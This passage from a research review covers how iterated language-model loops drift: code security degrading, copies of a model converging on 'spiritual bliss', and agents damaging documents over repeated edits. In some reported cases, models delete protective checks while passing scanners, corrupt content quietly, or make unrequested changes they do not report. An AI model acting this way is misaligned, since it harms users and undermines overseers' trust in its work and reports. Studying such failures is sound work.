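Security can decline as well. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure programs in C and Java. GPT-4o revised each of them ten times under four kinds of prompt, which asked for efficiency, new features, better security or unspecified improvement. Using automatic scanners and manual review, the researchers found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per program in the early rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three. In one chain, a request for efficiency led the model to remove a check on memory bounds in the first round, and by the tenth the code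 could write outside its allotted memory.

Prompts for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, compared with 38 for prompts for security. The task itself explains part of this difference, because a program that keeps gaining login methods and storage options has more places where vulnerabilities can occur. Vulnerabilities also rose with the complexity of the code. The study's abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but its results section does not give the counts behind this figure.

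Starting from secure programs also means that the number of vulnerabilities can only stay at zero or rise. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), a quarter to a third of the initial programs were insecure, and three rounds of reflection and revision raised the share of secure ones by 6.0, 1.7 and 1.0 percentage points. About 1% to 2% of programs became insecure again in the later rounds. Both studies' results could be explained if such loops move code towards a typical level of security, whether it starts above or below that level. But the studies used different models and instructions, so testing this would require running the same loop on both secure and insecure programs.

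Newer models seem to introduce fewer vulnerabilities. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, first ran 96 chains of ten revisions with GPT-4o, and 43.7% ended with more vulnerabilities of any severity than they started with. They then tested three newer models, counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. These increased in 10.5% of chains with GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3, and the average number per program hardly changed. Some of the apparent improvement over GPT-4o comes from this narrower count.

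An AI reviewer found more reliability problems, such as unfinished methods, in 42.5% to 52.5% of the three newer models' chains. But the average number of these problems fell slightly for two of the models. The code therefore seems to have improved in some chains and worsened in others, rather than declined steadily.

### What selection changes

In the loops described so far, each new program replaced the last one whether or not it was better. Evolutionary systems that use language models to write programs instead keep a collection of programs, score each new one and choose the better ones as starting points for further changes. The state of the loop is then the whole collection with its scores, and a bad change does no lasting harm because the system can discard it.

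Suppose a model changes program A into program B with probability 0.1 and changes B back into A with probability 0.9. Without selection, the chain spends 10% of its time on B in the long run. If B scores higher and the system rejects any change that lowers the score, a chain starting from A reaches B after ten attempts on average and stays there, even though the model alone produces A more often. If A and B score equally and the system accepts ties, the chain again spends 90% of its time on A. If the model never proposes B, the chain cannot reach it under any scoring rule.

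The model's habits should therefore show most clearly among programs that score equally well, and in the kinds of program that the search never tries. Gurkan and colleagues point out that designers have worked around such habits from the start, with three main methods:

- Archives keep programs of many different kinds, even if some of them score lower.
- Novelty rules reject a new program that is too similar to an existing one.
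- Niching divides the search into separate regions so that one successful design cannot take over.

A novelty rule can require many attempts when the model rarely proposes anything new. When told to apply a small mutation, Gemini produced about 0.7 new skeletons in 300 steps, or roughly one every 430 steps. Under the exploratory instruction, it produced one about every two steps. Rewording the prompt would therefore save far more effort than filtering out repeats. An archive helps in a different way, because even small changes produce varied programs when the starting programs are varied.

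With these additions, language models can find new programs. Gurkan and colleagues' review of systems for mathematical discovery and algorithm design notes that some of their solutions appear to go beyond the models' training data. The review also describes signs that the habits persist. Separate runs of LLaMEA, a system that designs optimisation algorithms, tend to arrive at structurally similar solutions. In Digital Red Queen, where programs compete against one another, the winners became alike in behaviour but not in code. Neither result is conclusive evidence that the habits persist, because a problem may have few good solutions. Running the same search with a random operator would help, since any clustering that remained would have to come from the scores and the selection rule.

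Selection also preserves only the properties it measures. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, gives an example from Reflexion, in which a model revises its work after reflecting on failed attempts. The tests that the model wrote for itself had a false-positive rate of 16.3% on a standard set of Python problems, so the loop sometimes accepted a wrong program. Feedback from real failures is more dependable. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models received error messages and details of failed tests on 32 problems that models had often got wrong. All four solved more of the problems than they had in a single attempt.

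Chen and colleagues tested how well different kinds of selection protect the security of code when GPT-5 Nano revises it ten times. When the system rejected every change that triggered a new warning from a security scanner, no chain ended with more vulnerabilities that the scanner could detect. An AI reviewer still found more hidden security problems in 20 of these 96 chains (20.8%), compared with 12 of 96 chains (12.5%) with no protection. Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged riskier changes, but with samples this small, the difference could be due to chance.

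One hidden problem arose when the model, asked to simplify the code, deleted a function that checked users' input. The remaining code passed the scanner because it matched none of the scanner's patterns for unsafe code. Chen and colleagues' system runs tests and the scanner, but it also identifies such protective functions beforehand and rejects any revision that removes them. This reduced the share of chains with more hidden problems to 2.1%. The system rejected 39% of the proposed changes and completed 77% of the requested revisions.

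## Conversations between copies of a model

Two copies of a chat model talking to each other often have no task to complete and no test that can reject a reply. Nobody has told them to paraphrase, copy or improve anything, so something else must set the direction of the conversation. It could be the training text, which includes many stories and essays about thinking machines. It could also be the set-up, since two polite speakers with nothing to do and no way to leave will probably run out of things to say. A third view, which applies mainly to conversations, is that the end state comes from the character an assistant acquires in post-training.

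### Why the replies feed back

In the usual experiment, a program starts with an open-ended message such as "You have complete freedom" and passes each copy's reply to the other for a fixed number of turns, often 30. Developers train chat models to take up whatever a user raises and to respond helpfully and warmly. A human user would eventually change the subject, object or leave, but here each copy receives replies as obliging as its own. Each reply also continues a growing transcript, so after ten exchanges of compliments, an eleventh is likely.

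Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 1, and each reply keeps a share r of the previous reply's warmth and adds a small amount b:

w(t+1) = r·w(t) + b

If r is below 1, warmth settles at b/(1 − r). With b = 0.02, that is 0.2 when r is 0.90 and 1 when r is 0.98. Both conversations start with nearly identical replies, but one ends up five times as warm as the other, so a modest change in how strongly a model mirrors its partner could greatly change the end state. The warmer conversation reaches only 0.45 after 30 turns, so a 30-turn limit would stop it less than halfway to its final level.

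This feedback can also occur with a single copy. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting the developer's tests of the model, describes conversations in which a user repeatedly sent only "hi". For about seven turns, the model remarked on the pattern. It then began a story, a newsletter or a series of fun facts and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The user's messages never changed, so the escalation must have come from the model's own earlier replies.

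### The "spiritual bliss" state

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published in 2025, describes the best-known end state. In 90% to 100% of interactions, two copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had moved to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty space in place of sentences. In one example, the copies exchanged "Namaste" and then wrote stage directions for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged without intentional training.

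Later accounts often overstate how common the state was. The forum comment *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts it at about 100% of open-ended conversations, and Ko and Geiping put it at more than 90%. In its card, Anthropic gives 90% to 100% only for the early turn towards philosophy, and writes "most" for the spiritual themes.

The word counts come from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one, 54 times on average. Some emoji averages are less representative. For example, a spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine tenths of the total.

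Claude also reached the bliss state in automated tests where Anthropic gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one, an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous reward-seeking. Claude's early messages set out a criminal network with encrypted communications and anonymous payments, and its last ones were Zen phrases about a gateless gate. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that he and his colleague Kyle Fish had seen such transcripts online but were surprised to find them in their own experiments. By then they had only "some guesses" about the cause.

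The bliss state did not appear when either copy could end the conversation at any time. The copies stopped after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they did not go on to spiritual themes, emoji or silence. The fixed number of turns therefore helps to produce the bliss state.

### How the end states changed between versions

For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several Claude models, using different phrasings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The topics and endings had changed sharply.

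| Model | Most common topic | A frequent ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Bliss state (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were about the conversation itself. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5. The older models favoured stars and infinity signs, while several of the later ones favoured waving hands and thumbs-up signs. Mythos Preview favoured handshakes, ocean waves and seedlings.

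The topics changed less than these percentages suggest. The "uncertainty" in Mythos Preview's conversations is mostly about whether it has experiences, and it typically opens by asking what the other copy's experience is like. Opus 4 opened with nearly the same question. A classifier that put both under one heading would have shown more continuity. The endings differ more clearly. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept breaking their promises not to reply.

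These differences show that not every chat model, or even every Claude model, reaches the bliss state under this procedure. They fit the view that post-training is responsible, but Anthropic does not isolate its effect, and a new version can also differ from the last in its training text. Anthropic describes the patterns as distinct "personalities" but leaves open whether they are anything more than trained habits of style. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, continues the series with a section on conversations between copies.

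Whether the bliss state has disappeared depends partly on its definition. Anthropic defines it by long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and reports none from the 4.5 generation onward. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it in the first half of its conversations and stayed there. In that study, a judge model assigned conversations to one of six phases, and the researchers counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as the bliss state. They might count an exchange of thumbs-up signs as symbolic compression, whereas Anthropic would class it as an emoji exchange.

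By the same measure, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, from three other companies, also reached the state. If their conversations really resemble those of Opus 4, a character that only Anthropic trains cannot fully explain the state. The companies may have given their models similar characters, trained them on similar text, or both.

### A comparison across companies

In an informal experiment in February 2026, a trainee in AI safety research had copies of the same model talk to each other, using models from many companies. Each model had the system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) "You are a helpful assistant". Each conversation began with one of five open-ended messages and ran for 30 turns. For most of the leading models, the conversations ended in a recognisable way. Copies of GPT-5.2 designed protocols and decision rules. Copies of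 Grok 4.1 Fast produced ecstatic strings of invented words, such as "HYPERBIGBANG". Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the others.

GPT-5.2's habit of designing systems was hard to remove. When the trainee told it not to design systems but left the topic open, it still produced a full branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the trainee also told it to talk about climbing, it stayed on climbing in all three runs, but by the end it was analysing accidents as chains of failures, much as it analysed protocols.

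Pairing different models had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil" and wrote a five-clause covenant in its honour. Sonnet then wrote that they were probably in a loop, Grok carried on, and the conversation dwindled to silence. A reader of the results compressed the transcripts to measure how repetitive they were. Transcripts from pairs of different models shrank by a factor of three to four, and those from copies of Claude, GPT-5.2 or Grok by a factor of nine to 16. This suggests that pairs of different models repeat themselves less, although a file containing several similar conversations would also compress well.

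Other readers questioned the set-up. One noticed that the copies of Opus 4.5 seemed to know from the start that both speakers were AI models. A prompt about being a helpful assistant does not include that information, so the reader suspected that the program had used a different prompt. The same reader objected to an ending in which one copy claimed to have been human all along. That message began with a stray user-turn label, the other copy had replied with a question, and the conversation had stopped only because it reached the 30-turn limit. The trainee had seen this claim only once. An apparent end state can therefore be a passing error that occurred near the last turn.

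Another reader thought that messages such as "Go wherever feels right" might themselves invite spiritual talk, and proposed a more clinical opening. The climbing runs partly address this concern for GPT-5.2, whose conversations didn't usually end in spiritual talk anyway. The objection still applies to models whose conversations do end that way.

The starting transcript can matter even more than the opening message. GPT-4o reached at least two different end states, depending on how the conversation started. Most of the roughly 30 conversations that another reader ran between copies of the model ended in repeated bullet points, often about technology. But when the conversation began with a mystical persona that had developed in earlier chats, GPT-4o answered in the same style, with invented symbols and talk of sanctuary and stillness.

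### Debates between the same and different models

Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. The two sides were the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

The researchers subtracted each topic's average embedding from the embeddings of the replies on that topic. In self-play, the models' paths began in a shared region and separated into different ones. This result shows that models have habits that persist across topics. It cannot show that the model matters more than the topic, because the subtraction removed each topic's average effect.

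Ko and Geiping's evidence that the end regions are separate is a score above 1 for every model. The score divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbour by the squared spread of its own. But the average squared distance between two sets of points A and B is always

d²(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + (distance between centres)²

where W is the average squared distance of a set's points from their own centre. Dividing by W(A) can never give less than 1, and two completely overlapping sets with equal spread would score 2. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and four of the eight reported were below 2. For Nemotron, the centre of the nearest model's region was no further away than about 0.7 of Nemotron's own typical spread.

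Other checks are more convincing. The models still separated when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* also reports that end points from different seeds grouped by model, with some overlap.

The groups correspond to visible habits. A judge model scored every turn for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, at 0.33, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Grok 4.1 agreed least. Nemotron used forceful language and scored 0.84 for agreement. Models paired with Haiku also commented on the conversation more than they did in self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen most influenced how much their partners used flattery.

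To compare the models' influence on each other, Ko and Geiping drew a line from each model's self-play end point to its partner's and measured how far the model moved along it in mixed play. A value of 0 means that the model stayed at its own end point, and 1 means that it reached its partner's. Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Each of Haiku's five partners also moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward it, although with Qwen the difference was only 0.04. The result for GPT-4.1 nano is less reliable because the model appears in only one of the 17 reported pairings, with the closely related GPT-4o mini.

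These values can also suggest influence where there is none, because end points vary by chance. If one self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's end point, a repeat will probably end nearer. Two models with identical end regions and independent random variation would each seem to move about halfway towards the other. A model whose end points vary more would also seem easier to influence. Comparing each mixed debate with a second self-play debate would show how much of the movement is due to the partner's influence.

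The distance between the two end points avoids this problem, and it was 24% smaller on average in mixed play. The change ranged from a 68% reduction for the two GPT models to a slight increase for Grok and Gemini Flash. Part of the average reduction may occur because both models respond to the same transcript, so they mention the same details without adopting each other's habits. The transfer of Haiku's comments about the conversation is therefore better evidence that one model's manner affects another's.

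The debates also show that a loop does not always exaggerate a model's leanings. In the neutral version, each model reported its opinion on a five-point scale after every turn. Grok settled on the supportive side and Haiku somewhat below the midpoint, but neither became steadily more extreme. The warmth formula gives this result when a model carries over only part of its partner's position.

### Where a model's habits come from

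Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the bliss state, like the changes in repeatedly edited images, comes from a small bias that builds up through recursion. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. A language model asked to show some traits plays the kind of character who would have them, and so takes on that character's other traits too. Alexander thinks that in Claude's case the result was "kind of a hippie". This doesn't show when Claude answers a question about flatworm genetics, but when two copies talk with no other subject, each builds on the other's slight interest in spiritual matters.

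This account needs all three causes. Post-training selects the traits, the training text links those traits to spiritual interests, and the set-up lets the interests accumulate. The account explains the change in tone better than the choice of topic. Opus 4 often brought up consciousness in its first message, before any recursion, so its interest in the topic was already strong at the start of an open-ended conversation. The gratitude, mysticism and emoji grew over the following turns.

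The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah instead proposes an explanation based on the training text. This can cover several companies' models at once, since their training text probably overlaps a great deal. It accounts less well for the differences between Claude versions, unless the text changed as much as the endings of their conversations did. It would also need to explain why models trained on so much text about climbing, politics and cookery so often write about their own minds. Post-training is an obvious candidate, because it teaches a model to speak as an AI assistant, and two AI assistants without a task have little else in common to discuss.

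One version of the character view predicts that the assistant's character intensifies by the end state, and the other predicts that it fades. Ko and Geiping cite work that found a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to the assistant character. Models drifted along it in long conversations, especially when they reflected on themselves. The trainee who compared the companies' models likewise suspected that unfamiliar conversations return a model to its state before post-training.

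The trainee tested this idea on OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish versions saved at different points in post-training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate example answers. Early in this stage, copies talking to each other repeated lists of safety rules. Later in the stage, at step 6,000, every conversation alternated between the same paragraphs word for word. The next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, produced more varied conversations. Reinforcement learning then led to discussions of physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, it led to serene, meditative exchanges in four out of five conversations.

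All these versions came from the same kind of text predictor, so the differences between them are direct evidence that post-training affects the end state. It is less clear that a character was responsible, because the reinforcement learning used "verifiable rewards", which are given for answers that can be checked and have no obvious connection with serenity. The finished OLMo models also had no single typical ending and moved between various topics and repeated goodbyes. With only about five conversations per version, some of the differences may be due to chance.

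A stronger test would train two assistants from one text predictor, one warm and curious and the other brisk and practical. Researchers would run both assistants and the original predictor from the same varied openings, with and without the option to leave. If character matters most, the two assistants should reach different end states. If the training text matters most, the predictor should reach the same themes when it continues the opening of such a conversation. If the set-up matters most, changing the opening or allowing an exit should affect the outcome more than changing the assistant. The runs would also need to last well beyond 30 turns to distinguish lasting end states from slow drift.

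## Documents that agents edit many times

Most work has a correct result, unlike a conversation between two copies of a model with no task. If an agent (a model that uses tools such as file editors to carry out tasks) reorganises a company's ledger 20 times, the amounts should still be right at the end. Any errors may level off, with the first few edits doing most of the damage and later ones adding little or none, or they may keep accumulating with each edit.

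Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research published DELEGATE-52, a test of repeated document editing, in April 2026. It has 310 work environments in 52 domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, about five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

Every editing task comes with a second instruction that reverses the first. In the accounting example, one instruction tells the model to split a ledger into a separate file for each category, and the other tells it to merge the files back into one ledger. If s is the ledger, M is the model, and x and y are the two instructions, a round trip gives

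ŝ = M(M(s; x); y)

A perfect model would return the original ledger, so every document would be a fixed point of every round trip. A real model might leave an entry out of all the category files or copy an amount wrongly. The merge can't repair this, because each instruction starts a new session with only the current files. A standard run has 10 round trips, or 20 interactions, and cycles through the different edits.

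For each domain, a program parses the final document into its parts, such as ledger entries, and scores them against the original from 0 to 100. This score measures cumulative drift in content and ignores harmless differences in formatting. General measures of similarity would have missed much of the damage. When the two documents had similar lengths, the best alternative, a GPT 5.4 judge, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the parsed scores. AI judges and embeddings tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

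A model could also get a perfect score by ignoring both instructions. Laban and colleagues used an AI judge to check 12,409 single steps and found that models attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In about one step in six, the model did only part of the edit. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### Scores after 20 interactions

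Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a score of 80.9, Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1 and GPT 5.4 with 71.5. On average, the 19 models lost about half the content. All of them date from March 2026 or earlier, and scores had been rising quickly. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7.

Results from the first round trip poorly predicted results from the last. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started level, but GPT 5 ended at 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 at 64.1. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. In the first round trip, 14.9% of GPT 5's runs and 18.5% of Kimi K2.5's had a critical failure. By the end, the figures were 71.5% for GPT 5 and 61.3% for Kimi K2.5.

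Python programs degraded much less than most other documents. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification by the researchers, reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python, compared with 19% to 34% for strong models across all domains. Laban and colleagues suggest that models do best in structured fields where answers can be checked automatically during training. In a separate analysis of single round trips, GPT 5.2 also preserved repetitive, structured documents better than ordinary prose.

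The table shows how GPT 5.4's score depended on the conditions. The tests of document size and repeated edits used smaller sets of documents, so their rows are not directly comparable with the standard run.

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without the unneeded files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With basic tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
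| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| Varied edits, smaller set | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Same edit repeated, smaller set | 94.0 | 87.1 |

The gap between the smallest and largest documents grew from 7.2 points to 31.5 over repeated round trips, and Laban and colleagues write that the damage from larger documents "snowballs". But repetition widens almost any gap of this kind. If both sizes had kept losing content at the rate of their first round trip, the gap would have reached about 41 points.

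### Whether the losses level off

If every round trip keeps the same share r of what is left, the score after n round trips is

score = 100 × rⁿ

Laban and colleagues don't compare their results with this formula, but their published scores are enough to do so.

| Model | After the first round trip | Constant rate, after ten | Actual score after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
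| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 47 | 66.1 |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 31 | 49.5 |

All four models kept much more of their score than a constant rate of loss would predict. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the remaining score in the first round trip, 4.0% in the fourth and 0.8% in the tenth. The constant-rate formula already applies each loss only to what is left, so the fact that a model can't lose the same entry twice doesn't explain the difference.

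The loss may slow without ever stopping. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 interactions by repeating the same set of edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7, and none of the four models they tested showed signs of a plateau. GPT 5.4 lost 6.8 points between interactions 10 and 20, 6.1 between 20 and 40, and 4.8 between 40 and 80. If it kept losing about five points each time the number of edits doubled, its score would never level off. However, the later scores also fit a curve that flattens at around 56. The loss was 10.0 points from interaction 20 to 60 and 4.2 from 60 to 100, and if it kept shrinking in that proportion, the score would fall only about three more points. Runs of several hundred interactions would show which description is right.

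Repeated edits are one likely reason for the slowdown. When every round trip used the same edit, GPT 5.4 still scored 87.1 after ten round trips, about 20 points more than with varied edits on the same documents. The first few passes may put a document into a form that the same round trip leaves almost unchanged, which would make it nearly a fixed point. A different edit can then damage parts that the first one did not affect. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT 5.4's loss per round trip had already fallen from 5.7% to 3.2% by the fifth, when most environments were still on their first cycle of edits.

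The average decline can also slow even when each document keeps losing content at a constant rate. Suppose a third of the documents lose 17.1% of their remaining content in every round trip and the others lose nothing. The average score would be 94.3 after one round trip, 79.7 after five and 71.8 after ten, close to GPT 5.4's actual scores of 94.3, 79.4 and 71.5. The real division can't be this simple, since the average would then never fall below about 67, but a mixture of fragile and robust documents could explain most of the curve.

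The pattern of critical failures fits this explanation. GPT 5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs. Among runs with no critical failure in the first nine round trips, only about 4% had one in the tenth. Perhaps only the robust documents were left by then, or perhaps documents become easier to preserve after a few edits. Tracking each document's scores would help distinguish these possibilities.

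Earlier damage may also leave less for later edits to change. In the lowest-scoring steps, about 8% of instructions could no longer be carried out because the document had lost the parts they referred to.

The scoring method can make outputs appear to have settled when they are still changing. In a small test with photographs, Gemini 3 Pro Image's score fell to 28.5 after eight interactions and then stayed between about 27 and 30. The score measures only cumulative drift, so the pictures could still have been changing.

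### Scattered errors or a drift towards habits

Most of the measured damage came from critical failures, which made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of the losses of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus. These failures included invented content, wrong arithmetic, duplicated entries and skipped instructions to reverse an edit. In other round trips, the models often preserved a document almost perfectly. If repeated editing pulled documents towards a model's habits, one would instead expect many small changes in a similar direction, as when a paraphrase loop keeps returning to the same synonyms.

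Laban and colleagues also separated deleted content from corrupted content, which is still present but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 75, they attribute 10 points of the loss to deletion and 15 to corruption. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Corruption is harder for a user to notice because the document keeps its length and general appearance.

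This evidence suggests that repeated editing introduces scattered errors rather than moving documents towards a common end state, at least for facts and structure. It is weak evidence about style, because the scoring is designed to ignore differences in wording that don't change the content. A ledger's notes and a recipe's instructions could drift towards the same bland phrasing without lowering the score. Laban and colleagues also compared each damaged document only with its own original, so they could not tell whether different documents became more alike.

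In a Hacker News discussion of the paper, one commenter recalled that agents tended to remove a crude phrase from his or her project's README, the file that introduces a software project, whenever they edited it for some other reason. Sometimes they didn't report the change. This is only one person's recollection, but a model with a habit of making the same unrequested change drifts in a consistent direction.

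### Targeted edits and full rewrites

The result with basic tools drew the most criticism. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code, and all four did worse than without tools. In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the software developer Simon Willison objects that a model that reads a whole file and writes it out again is still copying everything. Modern coding agents have tools that replace only a chosen passage. He therefore argues that the results depend more on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, than on the models.

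The developer Ronacher describes an editing tool in which the model supplies the old text and its replacement, and the harness makes the change. If the request is invalid, the model receives an error message and usually tries again. The model doesn't reproduce text outside the chosen passage, so it can't miscopy it.

Suppose a model miscopies one token in 100,000. Rewriting a 4,000-token file 20 times means copying 80,000 tokens, which gives a 55% chance of at least one error. If each of the 20 edits produces only 100 tokens, the chance is 2%. Full rewriting also uses more output tokens. *LEDGER* (2026), which tests a system for editing long documents section by section, notes that regenerating a whole document would take 5,000 to 100,000 output tokens per edit in its tests.

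However, small copying errors did not cause most of the damage in DELEGATE-52. A replacement tool would also help little with splitting a ledger by category, because that edit involves every entry. The models were allowed to write a short program that would sort the entries without retyping the amounts, but GPT 5.4 wrote files out directly in roughly half of its runs. Willison's criticism is strongest for small corrections to long files, and weaker for the large reorganisations that make up much of this test. Microsoft accepts that the harness does not represent specialised commercial systems, and calls the benchmark a stress test.

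Developers also disagreed about whether targeted tools are more accurate. On Hacker News, a developer of coding agents doubted that replacement beats a full rewrite with current models. Another commenter had tested both, found that models handled them well, and suggested that agents use replacement mainly for speed and cost. A third complained that Claude Code loses comments when it moves a function to another file, because it has to retype the function instead of cutting and pasting it.

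The best tool may also depend on the model. Willison (2026) reports Ronacher's theory that Anthropic's recent models are more likely to misuse the editing tools of other harnesses because Anthropic trained them on the replacement tool in its own product, Claude Code. OpenAI has trained its models on a different tool. A fair test of targeted editing would therefore give each model the tool it was trained to use.

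*PatchWrite* (2026) shows how a missing command in an editing tool can bring back full rewrites. It inserts faults into AI-drafted scientific manuscripts and has a model repair them with short edits to numbered lines. If the proposed edit is invalid, the system rewrites a whole section, which in one case damaged a correct line. The system resorted to rewriting in 25% of 192 repairs, all involving two kinds of fault that the model tried to fix by deleting a line, which the editing commands did not allow.

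Targeted edits can also change too little. If an author corrects a result in one paragraph of a scientific paper, a conclusion elsewhere may still depend on the old value. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether five systems updated such statements, using 461 difficult cases in 89 manuscripts. The best system updated about 70% of them and the weakest about 15%. Find-and-replace can't update any of them, because the test counts only statements that don't repeat the old wording. When the best model had to plan its changes first, its score fell to about 56%.

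Instructions can limit unnecessary changes. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), asking models to keep edits small reduced excess changes to code in all 50 settings tested and raised the share of correct repairs in 40 of them. Larger models and models that reasoned first did not reliably make smaller edits.

### Checks and newer agents

Danjou, in *the hidden corruption tax of ai delegation*, argues for continuing to delegate but checking the results automatically, as programmers already do to catch human mistakes. Their checks include linters, which scan code for likely errors, and tests that run after every change. This may work well for Python, but a ledger can have a valid format and still contain a wrong amount.

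*TeXFix-Bench* (2026) measured how much such a check can miss. It had models repair faulty document source files and tested whether each repaired file compiled into a finished document. Depending on the model, 13.6% to 18.5% of the repairs that compiled had lost or altered a substantial part of the text. The typical repair preserved everything, so the damage was again concentrated in a minority of cases. Qwen3.7-max produced the fewest files that compiled, but it was among the best models at preserving the text in those files. Choosing a model by its compile rate alone could therefore increase the damage.

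Better harnesses can greatly improve results on single tasks. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models a standard exam in office software. GPT-5.5 scored 36.2% in a single turn and 68.8% as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which could run and correct its work. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 36.6% to 53.0% in Claude Code. In DELEGATE-52, by contrast, basic tools made results worse. But each task in the *Mind the Gap* exam starts from a fresh file, so its results don't show whether damage would build up over 20 edits. *WordEval* (2026), a later test of editing in Microsoft Word, warns that high scores do not imply safe behaviour in long workflows.

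The clearest newer evidence that errors accumulate comes from *MT-Web2Code* (2026), in which 13 coding agents repaired web pages over several turns of similar difficulty. Each turn began with either the correct version of the page from the turn before or the agent's own output. The agents performed similarly to one another when they started from correct pages, but their performance fell substantially over the turns when they started from their own output. This shows that newer agents can still accumulate errors, and that the cause is the state they inherit, not just the difficulty of later edits. The results do not update the DELEGATE-52 scores, because the task and the scoring are different.

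Outside an experiment, nobody can give the agent a correct version of the next page, but the agent can keep the file from before its last edit, compare the two versions and restore anything the instruction did not cover. An image editor can similarly paste a changed area back onto the original picture. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), a test of editing in Office files, recommends inspecting protected content after every edit, though it did not test whether this makes agents more reliable. The comparison can also be difficult. One of the paper's own checks rejected a correct figure because the reference value had been rounded.

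## Agent memory, relayed messages and outside feedback

An agent can restore a damaged file from an earlier copy, but its memory of the job is harder to protect. Most agents continue from a model-written summary of the work so far, and later summarise that summary together with whatever has happened since. This resembles a paraphrase loop, except that the agent also reads files, runs programs and hears from people between summaries. If these sources supply the details missing from its summaries, the agent may avoid the end states that closed loops reach.

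### How compaction forms a loop

During a long job, the agent's record of instructions, replies, file contents and program output exceeds the limit of the model's context, and the agent has to compact it. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how OpenAI's Codex does this. When the record passes a threshold set below the limit, Codex sends all of it to the model with a fixed request for a summary. The summary replaces the record, and work continues. New messages and results then pile up behind the summary until the total passes the threshold again:

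m(t+1) ~ C(· | m(t), e(t))

Here m(t) is the summary after t compactions, e(t) is everything that has happened since, and C is the model with its summarising instruction. If a detail is missing from both m(t) and e(t), it isn't in the model's input, so the next summary can include it only through a correct guess.

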